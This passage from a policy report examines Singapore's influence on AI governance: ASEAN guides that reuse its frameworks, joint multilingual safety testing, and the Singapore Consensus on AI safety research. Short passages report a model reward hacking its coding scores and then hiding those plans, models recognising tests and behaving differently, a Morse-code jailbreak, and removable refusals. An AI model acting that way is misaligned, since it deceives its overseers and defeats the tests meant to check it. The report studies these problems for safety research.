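Singapore went ahead with its own guide as the basis for assessment, so buyers there got a list of firms sooner. But the accreditation gives little assurance to anyone who doesn't already trust IMDA and the Foundation. If ISO/IEC 42119-8 is published, accreditors in several countries could eventually use it as a common basis for assessing these firms.

Singapore also has competition from CREST, an international membership body for cybersecurity firms, which launched its own accreditation standard for AI testing in 2026, according to SecurityBrief US. CREST already accredits security testers that work across borders, so a firm whose clients mostly worry about attacks on their AI might find CREST's accreditation more useful abroad than Singapore's.

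## What other governments have taken up

No foreign government appears to recognise Singapore's accreditation of testing firms, but many have endorsed documents that Singapore helped write. The most important are two guides that ASEAN adopted when it had ten member states. Singapore also produced a playbook on AI policy with Rwanda, and it tests AI models jointly with other countries' safety institutes.

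### Influence and common ancestry

Two AI governance documents can agree without either having influenced the other. In May 2019 the OECD adopted AI principles that cover well-being, fairness, transparency, robustness and accountability, and most later frameworks contain similar principles. For example, AI Verify's principle on "inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being" closely resembles the OECD's first principle. If Thailand published a framework with the same principle, the wording could have come from AI Verify or directly from the OECD.

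Scholars who compare old manuscripts have the same problem, and one way they address it is by looking for shared mistakes. Two scribes may write down the same common saying independently, but if both misspell the same word in it, one probably copied the other or both copied the same faulty text. Shared arbitrary choices, such as the order of a list or an unusual example, are similar evidence of copying. Citations and drafting records are more direct evidence, and dates can rule out a supposed source that was written too late.

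### The 2024 ASEAN guide

ASEAN launched its Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in Singapore on 2 February 2024. The guide is voluntary and mainly covers conventional AI. ASEAN (2024) sorts its advice to companies into four areas: internal governance, the level of human involvement in decisions, operations management, and communication with stakeholders. The same four areas appear in the same order in PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), the second edition of a framework Singapore first issued in 2019. The short descriptions under the four headings are also the same, apart from punctuation.

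The resemblance continues in the details:

| Subject | Singapore, 2020 | ASEAN, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the method | "to aid organisations in setting its risk appetite" | "to aid organisations in setting its risk appetite" |
| A person who supervises the AI | "Human-over-the-loop (or human-on-the-loop)" | "Human-over-the-loop" |
| Where human control won't work | "impractical in the case of driverless vehicles" | "impractical in the case of driverless vehicles" |
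| A risk that appears only in groups | "herding behaviour, increasing overall market volatility" | "market volatility could be increased due to herding behaviour" |

The first row contains a shared mistake, since "its" should be "their". Nobody would arrive at that phrase independently by following the OECD.

The dates support the same conclusion. Singapore's first edition came out in January 2019, four months before the OECD adopted its principles, and already had four corresponding sections. The PDPC renamed two of them in the second edition in 2020, for example changing "Customer Relationship Management" to "Stakeholder interaction and communication". The ASEAN guide uses the new names, so it is almost certainly based on the second edition.

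The guide's seven principles cover familiar subjects such as transparency, fairness and accountability. They probably resemble Singapore's because both ASEAN and Singapore borrowed from Europe. The guide's heading "Privacy and Data Governance" matches one in the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, which ASEAN cites as a reference, and AI Verify's "human agency and oversight" matches another. Singapore may also have had some influence on these shared sources, since it took part in the expert groups that advised the European Commission and the OECD.

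### Who drafted it

IMDA's account of how the guide was drafted supports the comparison. In *The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, its entry for a prize run by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, IMDA says that Singapore led the work from August 2022 to February 2024. A prize entrant has reason to exaggerate its role, but the guide's wording makes this claim easy to believe.

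IMDA also lists the texts the drafters drew on, which include Singapore's framework and self-assessment guide, national strategies from Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand, and documents from the OECD, UNESCO, the EU, NIST, China, Japan and the UK. ASEAN's members, six partner governments (including the United States and China) and more than a dozen companies and associations gave their views. The Future of Privacy Forum, which wrote the analyses of AI Verify discussed earlier, was one of them.

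The guide had many sources, but its recommendations for companies follow Singapore's most closely. Three of its six case studies also come from Singapore, two from the government and one from UCARE.AI, a firm that helped design AI Verify.

The guide is limited evidence of uptake by other governments. Singapore was the lead drafter, so the presence of its text mostly shows that it reused its own work. The other ASEAN members did agree to the guide, and any of them could have objected because ASEAN works by consensus. But agreeing required little of them, since the guide isn't binding.

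### What ASEAN took from AI Verify

The guide borrowed structure from the older Model Framework rather than from AI Verify, perhaps because AI Verify was still a pilot. Work on the guide began three months after AI Verify's launch, so it could have used AI Verify's 11 principles or its method of linking principles to evidence.

ASEAN's guide recommends AI Verify as a tool. It gives AI Verify's fairness tests as an example of how to look for bias, and lists the toolkit among five tools for explaining a model's decisions. The section for governments uses AI Verify as its example of a tool that tests for several principles at once. The guide also describes the AI Verify Foundation as a way to involve outside developers.

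That counts as incorporation, the fourth level of uptake, because an official guide directs companies to AI Verify. It is a weak case, though, since a Philippine bank could follow the whole guide with other software, and ASEAN doesn't ask anyone to produce or accept an AI Verify report.

### The 2025 guide to generative AI

A year later ASEAN published an expanded guide on generative AI, which arranges its recommendations under nine headings, from accountability to "AI for Public Good" (ASEAN, 2025). AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) has the same nine in the same order. ASEAN is very unlikely to have independently chosen the same headings and put "Content Provenance" seventh, although many organisations would have included data, security and testing.

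Some of the wording matches too. Both documents refer to "multiple layers in the tech stack", call incident reporting "an established practice", and cite finance and healthcare as fields that already use outside checks. Singapore's framework proposes "food label"-type disclosure about AI models, and the ASEAN guide refers to "food or ingredient labels". The guide's methodology appendix lists Singapore's framework among dozens of sources, including the EU AI Act, NIST's frameworks and two Chinese declarations, but doesn't say where the nine headings came from.

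The ASEAN version is more cautious. On accountability, Singapore discusses who should pay when something goes wrong, and suggests indemnities, changes to the law and possibly no-fault insurance, which pays out regardless of who is to blame. ASEAN keeps the idea that developers, cloud providers and deployers share responsibility, but recommends only forums and perhaps a voluntary framework. A patient harmed by a clinic's chatbot, for example, might get compensation from no-fault insurance but not from a forum. Singapore had not adopted no-fault insurance either.

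The expanded guide includes Moonshot as one of four detailed case studies. ASEAN writes that industry is "actively" deploying it but doesn't name any companies.

The recommendations on testing could matter more. ASEAN suggests that its members develop benchmarks for the region's languages and cultures, and agree on a list of preferred evaluation tools. If Moonshot were on that list, a company in Jakarta would have a reason to use it that didn't depend on Singapore's market. But ASEAN repeatedly names ISO, NIST and the OECD when discussing which outside work its own guidelines should match. That policy, which Singapore also follows, gives the company as much reason to go straight to NIST as to go through AI Verify.

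### The working group and the safety network

Singapore led the drafting of the 2024 guide, which recommended an ASEAN working group on AI governance. ASEAN set one up the following month, with Singapore's IMDA as chair. According to IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)*, the group led the work on the expanded guide, and in January 2025 ministers widened its role to coordinating all of ASEAN's main AI initiatives.

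The group's standing has grown since. In January 2026 ASEAN's digital ministers called for members to harmonise their AI policies under the group's leadership, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Hanoi Digital Declaration*. DPEX Network's *ASEAN’s New AI and Data Frameworks Push Connectivity to Intelligence* reports that the group has developed a regional framework for testing and benchmarking AI, called the "ASEAN Safety Test". DPEX is a network for data protection professionals, not an ASEAN body, so this is weaker evidence than an official text. If the report is right, the framework's choice of tools will be a much better measure of Singapore's influence than another set of principles.

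ASEAN's leaders agreed in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025 to create a separate AI Safety Network, whose secretariat will also be in Kuala Lumpur, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* describes the network as supporting the working group and other existing bodies. Because the secretariat will be in Malaysia, its choice of AI Verify or Moonshot would be more convincing evidence of uptake than the same choice by a committee that IMDA chairs.

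### National policies

ASEAN encourages governments to refer to the 2024 guide when making policy, and IMDA said a regional framework would also help members without AI policies develop them. In one sign of interest, Open Development Myanmar's *Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (2025) lists a Khmer version of the expanded guide, available on a Cambodian ministry's website. The translation lets more officials and companies read the guide, but it doesn't show that Cambodia has changed any rules because of it.

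Diplomatic statements are even weaker evidence, because officials usually mention their own organisation's documents in them, whether or not anyone uses those documents. In January 2026, ministers from ASEAN and Japan mentioned both guides in the opening of their *ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers’ Joint Statement* (2026). In July, ASEAN's secretary-general called the 2024 guide "a baseline standard" for the region (*SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance*, 2026).

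It is unclear how far ASEAN members have built the guides, or AI Verify, into their own policies. Finding out would mean checking each national policy for the same marks that showed Singapore's influence on the ASEAN guide. A Vietnamese rule that requires human oversight of risky AI could come from almost anywhere. If it included the four areas or the term "human-over-the-loop", it would very probably descend from Singapore's framework, perhaps through ASEAN. To count as uptake of AI Verify, it would also need something specific to AI Verify, such as a reference to the toolkit or a list of checks with the same numbering. The numbering of the "Organisational Considerations" items helped trace NIST's text into AI Verify in the same way.

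### The AI Playbook for Small States

While the ASEAN guides are for Singapore's neighbours, the AI Playbook for Small States is for small countries that otherwise have little in common. It came out of the Digital Forum of Small States, which began in 2022. Singapore convenes the forum, which brings together officials responsible for digital policy. IMDA and Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation launched the Playbook at the United Nations in New York on 22 September 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*.

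The Playbook collects examples of how members have carried out their AI strategies, and covers governance, safety and AI's effects on society. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Introduction of AI Playbook for Small States* lists the difficulties small states face: limited funding, small domestic markets, and shortages of data and skilled people. According to The New Times' *Rwanda, Singapore to lead development of AI governance playbook for small states*, the two countries called the project an AI "governance" playbook when they announced it in May 2024, and planned to cover the secure design, development, evaluation and use of AI systems. By September, the title no longer included "governance".

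AI Verify suits small states in some ways. It is free to download, and a government with a handful of AI specialists could point companies to it without writing its own framework. But the software doesn't come with test data or people who can interpret the results. Even X0PA needed about two weeks to learn the tool, and a health ministry with no data scientists would need much longer or have to hire someone.

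The Playbook is limited evidence of AI Verify's influence because members contributed their own practices, so an entry on AI Verify would be Singapore's description of its own tool. Rwanda's work on the project is evidence of good relations and of interest in the subject, but not of uptake. An example of uptake would be Rwanda asking companies that bid for government contracts to complete the AI Verify checklist.

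The Playbook has helped Singapore's reputation. RSIS (2025), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, cites it, AI Verify and the Singapore Consensus as part of the country's role as a "convenor and norm-setter". The Playbook is good evidence that Singapore can convene other countries, but setting norms requires those countries to change what they do afterwards.

### Joint testing with other safety institutes

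Singapore's most technical work with other governments takes place in a network of national AI safety institutes and similar bodies. The network launched in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The new name suits the network's joint exercises, whose main purpose was to learn how to test models rather than rank them.

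The network had run three such exercises by mid-2025. In the first, a pilot in November 2024, experts from Singapore, the UK and the US tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on its general academic knowledge, its ability to answer from a supplied text without inventing facts, and its performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results considerably.

Singapore led the second exercise, which tested whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. The institutes chose two models whose weights are public, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B. They translated prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, and kept English for comparison. The set had more than 6,000 prompts in five categories: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass the model's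 safeguards. Another language model and human reviewers marked the replies.

The models' safeguards varied by language and by type of harm, and the automated judge was more reliable in some cases than in others. The institutes concluded that testers need translations that fit the local culture, better-tested instructions for the judge and clearer rules for human reviewers. A bad translation can invalidate a test. If a translator renders the slang name of a drug literally, for example, the Telugu prompt may be about a household object. The model will then give a harmless answer, and the testers will record that its safeguard worked even though the prompt didn't test it.

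In the third exercise, on agents, Singapore led the tests for data leaks and fraud, and the UK led those on cybersecurity.

The finding about small differences is discouraging for anyone who hopes countries will accept each other's test results. Suppose institutes in Singapore and Canada send the same 500 dangerous prompts to the same chatbot and get the same replies. It refuses 400 outright, answers 40 in full, and responds to the other 60 with a warning followed by some of the information. If Singapore counts those 60 as safe, the chatbot scores 92%. If Canada counts them as unsafe, it scores 80%. A buyer who requires 90% would accept the chatbot based on Singapore's report but reject it based on Canada's.

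In practice, tests would differ in more than their marking, because testers also choose the prompts, the translations, the judge and the model's settings, such as how much randomness to allow in its replies. A crosswalk can't remove these differences. It can show that two frameworks both call for safety tests, but not that a score of 92% means the same under each.

Testers can still exchange results if they also share enough of the method. The Canadian institute could rerun Singapore's test with the same prompts, settings and marking rules, or apply its own rule to the 60 disputed replies. Either would be slower than accepting a certificate but would take much less work than designing a new test. ISO/IEC 42119-8 could help by making testers document these choices.

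The institutes tested models with a method they had developed together, so the exercises do not show reliance on AI Verify. They are still better evidence of Singapore's standing than the guides or the Playbook, because other governments gave their experts' time to work that Singapore led and could check the findings themselves. The exercises' influence may also last longer, because the proposal for ISO/IEC 42119-8 cites the first two.

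## The 2025 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research

Scientists, company staff and officials from 11 countries contributed to the Singapore Consensus, a list of research problems in AI safety. It covers general-purpose AI, systems that can do a wide range of tasks, such as the models behind chatbots and agents. It is separate from AI Verify, which its main text doesn't mention. Companies can't use the Consensus to test their systems. But commentators cite the two together as signs of Singapore's influence, and some of the same people worked on both.

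### How a committee and a conference wrote it

In February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the joint declaration at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The next summit was a year away, and Singapore's government held a conference in the meantime, according to *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash* (Davies, 2025). Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped plan the conference, told Davies that Paris had left "a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety".

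The International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety took place on 26 April 2025 with more than 100 participants. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a planning committee of eight wrote a consultation draft of the text. Its members were Max Tegmark; Yoshua Bengio and Tegan Maharaj of the Canadian institute Mila; Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of Berkeley; Luke Ong of NTU in Singapore; and Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

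The committee drew on the International AI Safety Report, a review of AI risks that Bengio chairs and 33 governments back, and on at least 13 existing research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and NIST. All the participants received the draft and commented in writing and in person over several rounds. The final text, Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), came out on 8 May and appeared on the preprint server arXiv in June. Twelve days is little time to finish a report with over 100 contributors, so the participants probably amended a nearly complete text.

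Of Singapore's agencies, IMDA had the most visible role, with two officials, Lee Wan Sie and Vanessa Wilfred, among the five writing coordinators. The other three were Tegmark and the researchers Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and the AI Verify Foundation each had one listed contributor. By May 2026, Lee was also executive director of the AI Verify Foundation, according to its *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact*.

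### The three areas of research

**Assessing risk** means finding out how likely and how severe a harm is. One research problem is measurement. A model may do well on a test because it has learned to take tests, or it may behave differently in real use. Nobody has a precise way to measure an abstract trait such as deceptiveness. Current tests also can't rule out a harmful behaviour. Researchers discovered only after one system's release that it gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code.

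Another problem is how to run "uplift studies", which compare people who have an AI system with people who don't. Suppose 20 of 50 people succeed at a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task with a chatbot's help, and 15 of another 50 succeed with only a search engine. The uplift is 10 percentage points, but with groups this small, a gap this large could easily arise by chance.

Outside audits raise a third problem, because developers don't want to reveal their models and auditors don't want to reveal their tests. Ideally, a secure arrangement would keep the auditor from copying the model and the developer from seeing which tests the auditor runs. Song and colleagues write that such methods are known to be possible, but that someone still has to work out how much access each kind of test needs and build the systems.

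**Developing trustworthy systems** starts with specifying what a system should do, which is difficult. A chatbot trained to say things that users approve of may learn to flatter them. In one documented case, an AI system looked for weaknesses in how its programming work was scored and wrote "let's hack". When the developer trained it to stop making such plans, it learned to hide them.

Building a system raises other problems, such as how to protect models whose weights anyone can download. A developer can train such a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a user can often undo this with a few dozen steps of further training. Researchers want safeguards that survive this retraining, but none worked well in 2025.

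The last step is verification, which checks that the system meets its specification. The strongest kind, a mathematical proof, gives complete certainty if its assumptions hold. In 2025, nobody could prove much about the behaviour of a large language model, though proofs about smaller pieces, such as AI-written code, looked more practical. A proof also can't fix a bad specification, so the flattering chatbot could be proven to do what its developer had asked for.

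**Monitoring and intervening after deployment** covers ways to watch how systems behave in use and to override or stop them. It also covers tracking AI systems, AI-generated content and incidents in the wider world, and preparing society to cope when something goes wrong.

### Overlapping layers of defence

Song and colleagues arrange the areas as "defence in depth", an engineering term for using several safeguards so that no single one has to be perfect. For example, a chatbot might receive 10,000 dangerous requests. If its training stops 90% of them, a filter stops 90% of the rest, and a monitoring system stops 90% of what remains, ten get through.

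That calculation assumes the layers fail independently. If 300 of the requests are in a language that none of the three layers handles well, all 300 may get through, and a fourth layer with the same weakness wouldn't help. This is plausible, because safeguards varied by language in the joint tests that Singapore led in 2025.

The layers also overlap, and sometimes the same safeguard belongs in two of them. A filter that blocks questions about weapons is part of the design if the "system" includes the filter, but a control from outside if the "system" is only the language model. (The published caption for this example gives the wrong area numbers.)

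*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which updates the 2025 Consensus, gives a better reason to doubt that the layers are independent. It reports that some models can now recognise a test and change their behaviour. The testing organisation Apollo Research saw so much of this in Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests couldn't provide reliable evidence about the model's alignment. A model that behaves well whenever it seems to be observed could pass its tests before release and look fine to a monitoring system afterwards.

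### Why rivals might share safety research

The Consensus's main argument for international cooperation is that competitors have "areas of mutual interest". Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but share information about safety, because a crash makes passengers afraid of flying in general. Song and colleagues think AI companies and countries could likewise share risk thresholds, records of serious incidents, and warnings about models that criminals could misuse. Tegmark told Davies that companies can do this without sharing their "secret sauce".

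Suppose developer A has a test that reveals a serious fault, and developer B could use it to cut its own chance of an accident from 3% to 1%. If the backlash after an accident at B would cost A $1 billion, sharing the test is worth $20 million to A, and A should share it if the lost advantage would cost less than that. But if B could also use the test to build a better product, and A would lose $50 million in sales, A has a good commercial reason to keep the test secret, even though sharing it would make the public safer.

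The argument therefore depends on how much safety research helps a competitor. The 2025 text defines areas of mutual interest as research that developers "would find it in their self-interest to share widely". The 2026 text refers to research with "minimal downside risks", which is a weaker claim. In the example, the first definition means A gains more than it loses. The second means only that A loses little, which won't persuade A to do anything if it also gains little.

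### Safety research that also improves capabilities

Both editions rely on *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), in which Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues examine this difficulty in detail. They identify four risks of working with a rival: the research may make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

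The first two risks are real. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes models safer but also more useful. Testers also try to draw out a model's best performance so that they don't underestimate it. One way is to tell the model to "think step by step", which worked so well that developers added it to the standing instructions of some reasoning models.

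Bucknall and colleagues also cite an encouraging precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. It could share them because the locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Some AI safety research, such as work on a common definition of a serious incident, can be separated from the technology in the same way, but a method for training a safer model usually can't.

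They compare four areas of work on this basis. They judge verification (ways to check claims about AI systems) and shared protocols to be less challenging for rivals than shared infrastructure and evaluations. They say that testing whether a model produces biased text reveals little sensitive information, while testing its ability to attack a power grid may require details of the grid. They name Moonshot, Singapore's evaluation tool, as infrastructure that probably wouldn't expose secrets.

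Song and colleagues cite this paper for promising areas including verification, risk-management standards and "risk evaluations". The paper supports the first two better than the third. The 2025 Consensus concedes that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share, but the problem remains. Bengio and colleagues say better tests of dangerous capabilities are a shared global interest and could become critical within months. Those tests are among the hardest for rivals to develop together.

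Bucknall and colleagues also assess only the risks of cooperation in each area and deliberately don't investigate the benefits, so they can't show that developer A would gain on balance. Their paper isn't independent support either, since Bengio and Mindermann are among its authors. The argument for sharing is strong for incident reports and thresholds, where the loss is small and the gain is easy to see, but it still rests mostly on hope for research on building or probing the most capable models.

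### What the contributors agreed to

The Consensus lists contributors, who took part "in their individual capacities"; no one signed it as governments sign a declaration. The two OpenAI researchers on the list therefore didn't commit OpenAI to funding, sharing or even agreeing with anything. Song and colleagues describe rounds of comments but no vote, and they don't record who objected to what. Davies reported that "leaders from 11 countries" attended, which makes the meeting sound more like a summit than it was.

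Bucknall and colleagues would call this "coordination", in which parties acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals separately, rather than "collaboration", in which they work together.

The 2025 list is still impressively broad, with staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and officials from the safety institutes of the UK, Japan and South Korea. About 15 people came from Chinese organisations, eight of them from Tsinghua. Chinese and American scientists were already used to working together, though their governments cooperate much less. Bucknall and colleagues report that China has been American researchers' most frequent foreign partner on AI safety papers since 2017, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author.

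The 2025 list has nobody from a US federal agency or the large Chinese technology companies, such as Alibaba or Huawei. It also seems to have nobody from any ASEAN country other than Singapore, although *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article by IMDA representatives on the OECD's AI website, recommends the Consensus to ASEAN as "a common language for international collaboration".

The participants also chose to attend a conference on AI safety, and researchers who consider the subject a distraction had little reason to go. The document is therefore better evidence of agreement within the AI safety field than among AI researchers in general.

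Song and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI. Some consider this implausible in the next several years, and others consider it likely. Both groups can support the same research because both can want better evidence on the question. That makes the Consensus possible, but it also means that a minister can't cite it as proof that scientists do or don't expect a catastrophe.

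### Priorities without a ranking, and no policy

Despite the word "priorities" in its title, the 2025 Singapore Consensus does not rank the dozens of research areas it covers, which range from watermarks to formal proofs, or estimate what they would cost. Agreement is easier without a ranking because nobody's preferred area has to lose. But a funder with $10 million who must choose between better measurement of risk and safeguards for downloadable models would find both recommended, with no ranking to help decide between them.

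*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from the Singapore Conference on AI, aims to identify research areas that people broadly agree are valuable, and says it still welcomes views. The planners had a reasonable motive for not ranking them, since a ranking would have been much harder to agree on, particularly within 12 days. But a list of valuable areas is less useful to a funder than a list of priorities.

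The organisers also excluded AI policy. The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems* describes the omission of political questions as intentional. Leaving them out very likely made the meeting easier to hold, because researchers from Beijing and California can discuss how to detect a faulty model without discussing export controls on computer chips. As a result, the document doesn't address who should make companies use the research results. Tegmark himself wanted governments to set safety standards for AI as they do for new drugs, but the Consensus leaves out proposals of this kind.

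Song and colleagues partly answer this by calling technical solutions "necessary but not sufficient". In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues go further, writing that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers. If that is right, some of the most serious problems in AI safety aren't research problems, and a research agenda alone can't solve them.

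### The second meeting, in May 2026

Singapore held a second International Scientific Exchange from 17 to 19 May 2026, according to IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026*. Over 100 people from 13 countries discussed an update, which came out in July.

All eight members of the 2025 committee returned, and six people joined them. The new members included Lee Wan Sie of IMDA, three people from Chinese organisations and the head of a frontier AI industry group. Chinese organisations now had five of the 14 seats. IMDA ran the secretariat with staff from two non-governmental groups, Concordia AI from Beijing and the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on the dangers of AI. The 2026 list gives the institute as Tegmark's affiliation. The contributors included staff from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, which filled the most obvious gap in the 2025 list.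 The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under China's industry ministry, also took part.

The update makes societal resilience a fourth area instead of part of the third. Bengio and colleagues explain that growing misuse has shown that prevention isn't enough. They also do more to pick out what is urgent, giving three priorities:

- preventing and withstanding misuse, particularly cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and sexual images made without consent
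- making downloadable models safer, since these are now only about three to 12 months behind the best closed models
- testing and overseeing models that can recognise tests or undermine controls, including when developers use AI to supervise other AI

This is a much better guide for a funder than the 2025 list, though the three priorities are still broad and in no stated order. A new section also sorts the research by policy area and identifies where research isn't the main obstacle. On child sexual abuse material, for example, the science is comparatively mature, and the bigger problem is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that users can't easily remove.

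A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents. One is least privilege, or giving an agent only the access it needs. An agent that books business trips might get access to an employee's calendar and a payment card with a limit, but not to the whole mailbox. Others include being able to trace an agent's identity, audit its actions and interrupt it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some of the principles are much better established in practice than others, and that how many agents behave together is still an open research problem.

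The update also brings the Consensus closer to Singapore's testing programmes. Bengio and colleagues write that independent testing firms help turn research into repeatable tests, reports and certification schemes, and can support procurement decisions. The contributors included staff from AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering and Vulcan, three of the five firms that the AI Verify Foundation accredited that October under the scheme announced at the meeting. Firms that sell testing therefore had a chance to comment on the passage, though it may still be correct.

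### Official mentions and offers of money

Officials have mentioned the Consensus several times, mostly at events where Singapore was represented. It came up, for example, when Teo was introduced on a panel in February 2026. At a summit session in New Delhi the same day, Eileen Donahoe named it as a contribution by middle powers, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). Teo told that session that updating the Consensus was a priority for the next 12 months. The second meeting took place within three months, so Singapore at least kept that promise.

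The article on the OECD's website is weaker evidence than its location suggests, because IMDA's representatives wrote it and it carries a disclaimer that the views are their own. Citations of the Consensus in later editions of the International AI Safety Report would need similar care. The Consensus takes much of its material from that report, and Bengio, Mindermann and Casper worked on both, so such citations would mostly reflect the shared contributors.

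A funder choosing projects because the Consensus listed them would be better evidence that it is relied on. In May 2026, Teo (2026) welcomed "offers of funding to support the global research projects prioritised through the Consensus" in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*. But she named no funder, sum or project, and the offers may not lead to funding. She also said that the UN Development Programme was working with IMDA and a local research group to connect the discussions with the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

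Singapore's recent diplomacy overlaps with the Consensus. In September 2026, Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, argued that countries could agree on evaluation and incident reporting (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). On 28 October, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents (AsiaOne, 2026, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*). The Consensus had recommended shared incident reporting in 2025, so it may have influenced both men. But the idea could also have come from many other sources, since Bucknall and colleagues had discussed common incident standards before the first conference and the aviation industry has shared accident data for decades.

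Singapore has also taken up policy, which the Consensus avoids. In September it proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety, according to *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026). A convention would need governments to agree on policy, and the scientists' meetings were not set up to seek that agreement.

### Research that would have happened anyway

It is hard to credit the Consensus with any particular piece of research because its planners compiled it from existing agendas. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already working on many of the listed problems and had published their own priorities before the conference. If Anthropic publishes a study of how to read a model's inner workings, the study matches a Consensus recommendation, but Anthropic would almost certainly have done it anyway. The 2026 update describes much new work on recognising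 tests, uplift and loss of control, but presents it as progress in the field and doesn't credit the 2025 document.

A citation isn't enough to show that the Consensus influenced research either. Suppose a university team has studied safeguards for downloadable models since 2023 and cites the Consensus in a 2026 grant application because the famous names on it make the subject look important. The team would have done the same research without it. If the funder rejected a similar application in 2024 and accepts this one because the Consensus lists the subject, the Consensus has made a difference, but through the funder's decision rather than the team's ideas.

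The best evidence would therefore come from funders. A call for proposals that names the Consensus and pays for a subject the funder had previously ignored would be fairly convincing. So would a joint project between Chinese and American teams who met at one of the two conferences, since a single laboratory couldn't have introduced them by publishing an agenda. Singapore could make such evidence much easier to trace by publishing which funders made the offers Teo mentioned, what they paid for, and whether the researchers had already been doing the same work.
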